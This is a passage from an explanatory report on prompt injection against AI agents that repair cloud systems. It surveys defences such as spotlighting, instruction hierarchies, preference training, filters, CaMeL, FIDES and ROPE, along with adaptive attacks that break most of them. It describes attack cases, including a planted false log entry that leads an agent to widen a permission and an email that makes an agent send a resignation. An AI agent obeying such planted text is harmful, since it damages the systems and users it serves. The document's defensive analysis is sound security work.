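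Thousands of companies may run the same model with similar instructions, so an attack that works on one may work on many others. If an attacker plants the same text in the logs of 100 companies and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of victims is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, the attacker would nearly always breach four companies or fewer. But if the agents are identical, the text would be more likely to fail everywhere or work almost everywhere, so a low average success rate would still include a small chance of many breaches at once.

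## Can a model or a filter learn to tell data from instructions?

Models and filters can learn to tell data from instructions well enough to stop most attacks, but researchers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence have usually broken it. Cloud agents face a further difficulty. The false repair in the online shop's log barely looks like an instruction, so a model could separate instructions from data perfectly and still believe it.

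### Marking outsiders' text

The simplest defence changes only the prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues developed one such technique at Microsoft and describe it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The developer's software alters untrusted text in an obvious way before the model reads it. In the system message, the developer explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

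Spotlighting comes in three forms. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so a log line might read "payment^service^returned^an^error". Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read without help.

Hines and colleagues tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack success rate was 50–60%. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to 0%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made many mistakes with encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for stronger models. They advised against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them.

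They saw the markers as a continuous signal of where the text came from, but Google's tests suggest a less encouraging explanation. Google inserted markers every eight characters into emails that its Gemini model was asked to summarise. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If that is right, the markers disrupted the attack's wording rather than helping the model treat the email as data. A plausible error report has no trigger phrase to break up, which may be why markers worked less well on NetInjectBench's strong attacks than on its weak ones.

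### Ranking the sources

OpenAI tried to train a model to tell data from instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages and to rank tool output last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it fits the higher-ranked ones.

The training data included both compatible and incompatible instructions. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. The correct response still fulfilled the whole request. For incompatible instructions, the correct response was whatever the model would have written without seeing them. Robustness to jailbreaks, which the training data didn't include, rose by over 30%, though the model sometimes refused harmless requests.

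Wallace and colleagues simplified their training data by treating every instruction found on a web page as incompatible. This suits a search assistant better than an agent that has to follow a README or a runbook.

A newer version of the method has four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the source at rank i would accept. Working down from the top rank:

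Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Under this rule, each source can narrow the agent's choices further, but a source that would leave no choices has no effect. In the shop example, the operations team wants the checkout page restored, and the log contains a recommendation to broaden a permission. The agent can do both, so it can follow the recommendation under the rule. A rule for settling conflicts doesn't help when the attacker avoids creating one. The team could create the conflict itself by stating in the system message that only the change-approval system can authorise permission changes, but this works only for dangers the team thinks of in advance.

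The training works fairly well for direct conflicts. Guo and colleagues used simple tasks that a short program could grade, while a second model kept revising its attacks against the model in training. The tasks also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model can score well on security by refusing nearly everything, as OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) points out. Across 16 benchmarks, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When human testers adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. In ordinary conversation, the trained model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

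Hierarchy training depends on the surrounding software giving each passage the right rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that once a passage has a privileged label, the model's training gives it more influence. In Unit 42's attack on the travel assistant, the poisoned summary ended up among the system instructions, so better hierarchy training might have made the attack stronger.

### Separate fields and preference training

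*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the parameterised query that Willison had hoped for. It gives the model one input for the instruction and another for the data. Ordinary, reliable code joins the two with reserved delimiters and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data, so an outsider can't forge the boundary exactly. But StruQ relies on training to make the model respect that boundary.

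The researchers left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to the data field of each example that had one, and the correct answer responded only to the original instruction. This training cut the success rate of every manually written attack on two small open models to 2% or less. The strongest automated attack still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama and 56% against Mistral.

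Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to the training objective. One of their examples asks the model to write a Python function for the task in the data field. The data field describes a task, deciding whether a number is prime, and then asks whether dinosaurs exist. The good answer, g, is the function. The bad answer, b, is that dinosaurs are extinct. If x is the whole input, StruQ minimises

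loss = −log p(g | x).

This makes the good answer more probable but involves the bad one only indirectly. A language model can produce so many different texts that raising the probability of one of them may hardly lower the probability of another. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(g | x) / p₀(g | x)] − β log [p(b | x) / p₀(b | x)] ).

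Here p₀ is the model's probability before this training, β is a scaling factor that SecAlign sets to 0.1, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and changes nothing else, the loss falls only to 0.66. If training also makes the bad answer a thousand times less probable, the loss falls to 0.38. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the model strongly away from the answer the attacker wants.

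On two instruction-tuned models, the strongest automated attacks succeeded 27% and 45% of the time against StruQ, but 1% and 8% against SecAlign. At the time, SecAlign was the first known method to keep the success rate of such attacks below 10%. Researchers have since applied preference training to instruction hierarchies. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to produce both the preferred and the rejected answer automatically, by running each of two competing instructions as a Python program.

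These early results are now mostly of historical interest. The models were small and had no tools, and an attack counted as successful if the answer began with a particular word. An attacker who wants to change a cloud permission doesn't need the model to abandon its task so obviously.

### Filters, and where they sit

A guardrail classifier checks text separately, without changing the agent's model. It scores each passage, and the surrounding software blocks or flags any that score above a threshold. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined four of these filters. Three were small language models that their developers had fine-tuned on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

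A developer can put a filter before the model, to check its input, or after it, to check its output. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer filters to their cloud customers. Most of a chatbot's input is the user's message, but an agent reads most of its text later, as tool results. In the shop, an automatic alert starts the agent. That alert may contain nothing suspicious, so a filter that checks only this first message will rightly approve it. The outsider's text will arrive a few tool calls later without passing through the filter. Shah found this gap in Bedrock Guardrails.

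Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context. In November 2025 it reported tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A good filter can therefore add a lot of protection, though the older safeguards added almost none.

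Better placement doesn't solve the problem of operational text. Shah ran several filters directly on poisoned logs, and they missed nearly everything. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) helps explain why. It defines prompt injection as text that is meant to influence a decision its source has no right to determine, whatever its wording. For example, a buyer in a dispute may submit evidence stating that the authorised refund is $1,074.99 when the order record says $899.99. That statement is relevant to the task and contains no command.

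Zhang and colleagues wrote 90 such cases, 31 of them about an agent that maintains a software project. Within each case, they kept the harmful outcome the same and varied the false belief that led to it. A defence that detects and removes injections reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%. But attacks that misrepresented what an observed value meant succeeded 9.5% of the time, and false claims about the current state of things 12.1%. To recognise a false claim of this last kind, such as "The payment service lacks a permission", a filter would have to check the payment service.

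OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own products in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), where Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that filters usually miss fully developed attacks. Detecting one becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", and the filter often lacks the context needed to do it. Using a more capable language model as the filter might help, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a model can also fall for an injection.

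### The cost of false alarms

An operator could lower the filter's threshold to catch more attacks, but the filter would then flag more harmless entries. Because attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 log entries a day and one of them is an attack. A filter that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless entries would raise about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones on an average day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. At five minutes each, checking the alarms would take an engineer more than eight hours a day, and the filter would still miss one attack in ten.

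The table changes the assumptions about the false-alarm rate and the frequency of attacks:

| Attacks | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| One a day | 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| One a day | 0.01% | 1 | 47% |
| One every 100 days | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09% |

For half of its alarms to be real, the filter can wrongly flag only about one harmless entry in 11,000, even if there is an attack every day. Most companies presumably face fewer attacks than that.

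The burden may be lighter in practice because logs are repetitive. If the same harmless message accounts for 80 of the 100 false alarms, an engineer can review it once and exempt it. But if the exemption covers a type of message, an attacker who can write text into messages of that type can use it to avoid detection.

Blocking flagged entries automatically saves the engineer's time, but the agent would lose about 100 harmless entries a day. These might include the ones that explain an outage, because genuine reports of missing permissions look a lot like the shop attacker's false one.

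### The attacker moves second

Most early defences were tested only against fixed sets of attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some of them designed to stop jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, against attackers who could adapt. The defences they broke included Google's own filter. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

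| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Separates instruction and data fields | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Uses an improved form of SecAlign | 96% |
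| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key when given the text | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The original SecAlign wasn't among the 12, but Narisetty and colleagues cite another study in which adaptive attacks on it succeeded 46% of the time on one benchmark and 88% on another.

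These figures don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They assumed that the attacker had a lot of computing power, and their automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score as feedback. An outsider who plants text in a company's logs would usually get much less feedback. The rates also don't rank the defences reliably, because different defences were given different tests.

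Still, human attackers succeeded despite limited feedback. In the researchers' online competition, more than 500 participants together broke every scenario in a selected subset. An automated search broke 69% of the same scenarios. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but that stacking several doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

### What training has achieved since

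The best reply to these results is that the broken defences used weak training. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when researchers generated new attacks against them throughout training. IH-Challenge trains language models this way, which cut the failure rate from 36.2% to 11.8% on attacks that human testers adapted.

OpenAI uses a similar cycle for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that learns from its successes and failures and can try each attack on a simulated victim first. In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the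 attacks that succeed against current ones.

OpenAI argues that this makes attacks harder and more expensive. If attempts are independent, cutting the success rate from 10% to 0.1% raises the average number needed from 10 to 1,000, and each failure gives the agent another chance to report the planted text.

Results for Anthropic's models also suggest progress. Narisetty and colleagues cite a Gray Swan test in which attacks on Opus 4.5 as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with 100. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 later had far lower rates, but on different tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic regards Opus 5 as nearly immune to prompt injection in its own software. In September 2026, however, Willison (2026) pointed to a reported break of Claude Code's auto mode running Opus 5. Anthropic relies heavily on that mode to protect users from prompt injection and had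 recently made it the default.

None of the three companies has promised a complete solution. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Google's Adam Gavish made a similar point in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (April 2026), writing that it isn't a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google keeps collecting new attacks, generates variations of them and retrains both its filters and Gemini. Anthropic was more hopeful in November 2025, when it set the goal of agents that can handle high-value tasks without significant risk, but it also called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk.

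OpenAI advises planning for the attacks that get through. Shadwell and Spânu compare an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company has separate software that limits how much the worker can give away.

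## Can the software around the model keep untrusted data from steering tool calls?

Ordinary software around the model can keep untrusted data from adding tool calls, however persuasive the data is, if the agent can choose its steps before reading anything an outsider has written. This is harder when the agent is repairing a cloud fault, because it has to read the logs to find out what needs repairing. The best designs limit how much the logs can affect the agent's tool calls, but they also stop the agent from finishing some legitimate tasks.

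### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller runs it and stores the email under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name. It issues a command to summarize $VAR1, so the controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2. The privileged model then issues a command to show $VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call,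 because the only model that is given the email has no tools.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its output is one of them and then pass that output to the privileged model. Cloud repair relies heavily on this exception.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to be complicated to build, and one mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also treats everything the user enters as trusted, so it would not have helped in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where an employee pasted in the attacker's prompt.

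### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, generalised the idea. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, they argue, the surrounding software should make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do:

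- Action selector: the model turns a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results.
- Plan then execute: the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data.
- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a tightly constrained answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers.
- Dual LLM: Willison's design.
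- Code then execute: the model writes a program that calls the tools and, where necessary, a quarantined model.
- Context minimisation: the software removes the user's prompt once the model has acted on it, so that an injection in the prompt can't shape the reply.

The second pattern is the simplest to add to an existing agent, but its guarantee is easy to overestimate. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The plan fixes which actions the agent takes, but injected text can still influence any argument the agent fills in later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command.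 Injected text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

This gap matters for the online shop. A sensible plan for a night-time outage might be to read the payment service's log and then correct the service's permissions. The outsider's text couldn't add a step that deletes a database, but it could still carry out the attack by determining which permission the agent grants.

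Restricting the format of tool-call arguments helps somewhat. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that responds to security alerts by choosing from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user. The model supplies the address or username, and ordinary software checks its format and inserts it into a prewritten command, so an outsider's text can't become a command. But the format check would also accept the address of an online shop's payment provider, and blocking that address would take down the shop's checkout page. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still influence which action and argument the model chooses.

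### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, tracks the arguments of tool calls as well as the actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it corrects a flaw in his two-model design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though the injected text never reached it.

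CaMeL handles such a request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program, in which each tool appears as a function.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted content, the interpreter calls a quarantined model with no tools, which must return a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
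4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their history, so an address taken from the notes counts as coming from the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient, in which case the interpreter stops the call or asks the user.

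DeepMind calls these labels capabilities. They describe where data came from, whereas the capabilities in Hardy's paper were references that gave their holder access to a file.

DeepMind tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent under attack completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence, and none of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The agent also used nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL. A loss of seven percentage points seems small for such a strong result.

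CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change the program and that an untrusted value can't reach an argument that the policy reserves for trusted values. The second guarantee covers only arguments that have a policy. DeepMind lists the need to write and maintain policies among CaMeL's main limitations, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out AWS's permission system. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent misleading text, such as a false summary that a person then acts on. Its developers showed that private information could also leak indirectly, through the way a program behaves while it runs.

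How much a defence reduces the number of tasks an agent completes depends heavily on the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. On the rest, a defence can hold the agent to its first plan with little effect on how many it completes. *AgentDyn* introduced 60 longer tasks that all require the agent to replan and to follow a helpful instruction from a third party. In later tests reported in *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed none of them. Investigating an outage is much more like these tasks than like emailing a schedule, because each log the agent reads determines where it should look next.

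### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES lets an agent revise its plan as it works. Like CaMeL, it relies on information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data by origin and uses the labels to decide what the data may influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules formally.

In the simplest version, every piece of data has an integrity label, either T for trusted or U for untrusted. If a value z depends on inputs x₁, …, xₙ, then

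label(z) = T if every input has the label T; otherwise label(z) = U.

A value takes the label of its least trusted input. The same rule applies to a model's output, which depends on everything in its context. If 50 messages in the context are trusted and one log line isn't, the model's next output is labeled untrusted.

A second rule decides whether a consequential tool call f(a₁, …, aₙ) may go ahead:

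allow the call only if the decision to call f and the arguments a₁, …, aₙ all have the label T.

An operator can relax this rule for arguments that seem harmless. For example, an agent might send a message containing untrusted text, as long as the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are trusted.

FIDES has a separate rule for secrets. Each value carries the set of people allowed to read it, and a value that combines two sources may go only to people allowed to read both. If Ana, Ben and Carla can read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev can read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of the two. This rule limits where the agent can send data after an injection, but it doesn't stop the injection from steering the agent.

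Under these rules alone, an ordinary agent would be unable to act once it read one untrusted line. FIDES delays this by hiding untrusted fields in variables, as Willison's controller does, while leaving trusted fields visible. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The agent can also read the variable itself, but its context then becomes untrusted and the software blocks later consequential calls.

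Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | No restrictions | Blocking rules, nothing hidden | FIDES with blocking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the unrestricted agent and none against FIDES. With the blocking rules turned off, 21 succeeded even though FIDES still hid untrusted data. The guarantee therefore comes from the rules, while hiding the data mainly lets the agent complete more tasks under them. A stronger model also completes more tasks, with OpenAI's o1 finishing 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES, compared with GPT-4o's 41%.

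Many of the banking failures occurred because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, which the rules are meant to prevent. A cloud team that wants its agent to follow a runbook would have the same problem unless it could protect the runbook from outsiders and label it as trusted.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which was a reasonable way to test the rules. An operator doesn't know which fields future attacks will use and has to work out who can write to each one. If the operator wrongly marks a field as trusted, the rules will let an attacker's text through. The rules in these tests also didn't require arguments to be trusted, so untrusted text could still affect the content of an approved message. FIDES tracks only direct flows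 of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer a secret.

In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Microsoft researchers Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual way of measuring how much such defenses reduce an agent's usefulness. Many real agents already ask a person to approve every consequential call, and unrestricted agents do well on benchmarks partly because the benchmarks don't count those approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that needed approval for each such call finished only 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without a person. FIDES finished 50.1%, because it needed approval only for calls that broke a rule. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1% because the model is given the labels and rules and can take them into account when planning.

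Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Endorsement would be risky for the shop. If an engineer endorsed the night's log because it looked genuine, the endorsement would also mark the outsider's text as trusted, and the agent could then act on that text without further approval.

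### What this means for the broken checkout page

Suppose the shop's team rebuilds its agent on these principles. It would first need to label the log field by field, because a single label for the whole file would be too crude. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud logs record many strings that outsiders choose, including the names of stored objects, request parameters and the text a browser sends to identify itself. The platform writes other fields, such as the time and the error code, so the team could trust those and mark the rest as untrusted.

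The label T (trusted) means that an outsider didn't write the value, but an outsider can still influence it by causing the event it describes. For example, anyone can cause an error by sending a bad request, and the platform will accurately record the error code.

The team can then separate the decisions it can make in advance from those that depend on the log. The table applies the designs above to the shop, where nobody has tested them.

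| Decision | Can the team settle it in advance? | What should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which service to investigate, and over what period | Yes | Trusted fields in the alert |
| Which records to read first | Yes | The team's written procedure |
| Which repairs the agent may make unattended | Yes | A short list kept by the team |
| What caused the fault | No | The log, checked against other records where possible |
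| Which listed repair to try | No | A choice among fixed options, informed by the log |
| Which permissions or software version to restore | Usually | The approved configuration or the last working release |
| Whether to make a repair that isn't on the list | No | An engineer |

During the outage, a quarantined model reads the log and has to return one of four answers: restart the service, go back to the previous release, restore the approved permissions, or call an engineer. The outsider's false report may well lead it to return "restore the approved permissions". The software then restores them from the approved configuration, which doesn't include the broader permission, so the attack fails and causes at most an unnecessary repair.

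FIDES supports this kind of arrangement. Its labels can record how much information a value can carry, and a policy may accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer while refusing untrusted text. A choice among four options carries only two bits, too few to hold a new instruction, but a single bit would be enough to cause a disaster if one option deleted the database and rebuilt it from a backup. The team has to be able to tolerate an outsider triggering any option on the list at any time, and repeatedly, because an agent that restarts the service every minute can cause an outage by itself.

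The design fails when the log contains a genuine report of a new need, such as a permission that the latest release requires but nobody has approved. That report would arrive by the same route as the outsider's false one, so a rule about origin must accept both or reject both. The agent could confirm that the permission is missing by finding the refused request in the platform's own records, but it would still need an engineer or an approval record to establish that the service should have it.

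Another approach is to remove outsiders' text before the model reads the log, as Pasquini and colleagues did. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this blocked their attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance. It suits faults unrelated to what customers typed, but for other faults the filter would remove the evidence.

### Checking each argument instead of the plan

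Ma and colleagues designed ROPE, published in August 2026, to recover some of the lost tasks. It lets the agent read everything and change its plan freely. It steps in only when the agent tries to change something or send data out, and then checks where each sensitive argument came from.

Before the task begins, a separate model called the router reads the user's request, but no outside data, and sets a rule for each sensitive tool-call argument. The strictest common rule requires the value to appear in the request. Other rules also accept values from an authenticated source that the request names, such as emails from a particular colleague, or from protected fields in the user's own records. For an irreversible action such as deleting a code repository, the default is to refuse every target, and the router can allow only a target that the request names. Ordinary code then compares each proposed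 value with the accepted sources. No model takes part in that check, so persuasive wording in the injected text cannot affect the result.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write will never reach an argument covered by one of these origin rules. The proof assumes that the platform reports origins truthfully, that the trusted records contain no values from outsiders, and that the list of sensitive tools and arguments is complete. They also prove that rewording an injection can't change whether a rule allows a given value, although it may change which calls the agent attempts.

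The proof doesn't show that the agent will choose the right value among the accepted ones. If the shop's approved configuration, a trusted source, gives the broader permission to another service, a rule that accepts any value in the configuration would let the agent give that permission to the payment service too. The team would have to limit the rule to the payment service's own entry.

On AgentDyn, with the small model GPT-4o-mini, ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6% with no defence to 0.3%. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 46.7% to 36.7%. With DRIFT, which compares the agent's actions with a plan drawn up from the request, that share was 18.3%. Attacks optimised by a program against each defence barely affected ROPE, but with one model they raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%.

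Ma and colleagues also examined all 51 attacks that got through across two benchmarks and several models. In 23 cases, the harm came from what the agent told its user, which ROPE doesn't check. In 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had chosen. In the remaining seven, the user had relied entirely on a source the attacker could write to for a sensitive value. These attacks don't contradict the proof, because no origin rule covered the part of each attack that did the damage.

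ROPE also blocked legitimate tasks, mostly because they needed a value that appeared only in untrusted text. This was true of 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had refused a call. One user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number was only in the bill. An attacker could have changed that number, so ROPE refused the payment. It would also refuse a cloud agent's call if the correct setting appeared only in an error message.

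The defense also needs a capable model as the router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. Cheaper routers sometimes chose looser rules than the defaults, and with one of them attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time. Forbidding any rule looser than the default brought the rate back to zero for every router, but with the cheaper ones the agent then completed only 15–18% of the tasks.

### Do these defences survive an attacker who adapts?

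Adaptive attacks broke most of the filters and training methods that had looked strong against fixed attacks, so they could also break defences outside the model. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that researchers had tested these defences almost entirely against fixed attacks. They then ran a small test of adaptive attacks on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as results come in, so that model is the obvious target.

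With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% of the time with Progent. An attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent's developers had found similarly low rates in their own tests of adaptive attacks.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers wrote a single attack by hand and used only eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. In one environment, no attack succeeded even without a defence. They suspect that making the injected text look harmless to the rule-writing model also made it less forceful to the agent, so the low rate may reflect a poor attack. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security products on this kind of design, though they are open about these limits. With Progent, task completion under attack also fell from 45.2%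 to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

### Attacks that stay on task

Progent did much worse against a different kind of attack, which Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark includes the buyer who inflates a refund, call task tampering. The injected text corrupts a decision the agent already has to make, such as how much access to give someone, rather than giving it a new task. In the software project cases, the attacker is an outside contributor whose text the agent has good reason to read.

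The table gives averages over five models. The attack success rates include attacks that combine several false claims.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | Checks tools and arguments against rules | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Checks that the request or apparently normal evidence supports each change | 9.8% | 78.9% |
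| DRIFT | Removes suspected injections and checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| DRIFT, removal only | Removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL | Requires trusted origins for important arguments | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent made almost no difference because the corrupted call uses a tool that the task requires. It blocked eight of the 116 corrupted calls made by the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely. DRIFT's plan didn't help either, since DRIFT did slightly better on both measures without it. The sixfold reduction in the June test was against attacks that tried to redirect the agent, often to an action its task didn't need, so an operator can't assume that it carries over to tampering.

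CaMeL resisted tampering because it checks where the amount or the recipient came from. But it finished only 13.3% of its tasks, which gave it fewer chances to do harm and may explain some of its low attack rate. These figures also depend on the policies Zhang and colleagues wrote for their own benchmark, and better policies might let it finish more tasks.

Knowing where data came from doesn't establish which questions it can settle. The shop's log is a proper source for which requests failed and when, but not for which permissions the payment service should have. This is true even of the log fields that the platform writes itself. The team has to specify in the policy which sources can settle each decision. A rule that takes the payment service's permissions only from the service's approved configuration would have stopped the outsider even if the model had accepted the whole false report.

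## How far does least privilege limit the damage?

Least privilege works because a cloud platform refuses any request that its policies don't allow, whatever the agent has read. If a team grants an agent's execution role only the permissions its task needs, an attacker who hijacks the agent gets only those permissions. This doesn't make hijacking less likely. Under a narrower role, the models in Shah's log tests would presumably issue the planted commands just as often, but the platform would refuse the ones that widen a permission or create a resource.

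How far least privilege limits the damage depends on which permissions the team grants the agent. The online shop's administrator had allowed the operations agent to change permissions, so the platform made the outsider's change.

### How policies combine

Several kinds of policy can apply to one request on AWS. AWS denies requests by default and checks every applicable policy for an explicit denial, which is final (AWS, 2025). If there is none, the request still needs a grant. The grant can come from a policy attached to the role or, for most resources in the same account, from a policy attached to the resource. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* calls the combined permissions a union because either grant is enough.

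Other policies grant nothing and only narrow what a role can do:

- A permissions boundary sets the maximum that the policies attached to a role can grant, according to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*.
- A session policy narrows one set of temporary credentials. Software supplies it when requesting them.
- Organisation policies apply across many accounts. Some limit what identities can do, and others limit what anyone can do to a resource.

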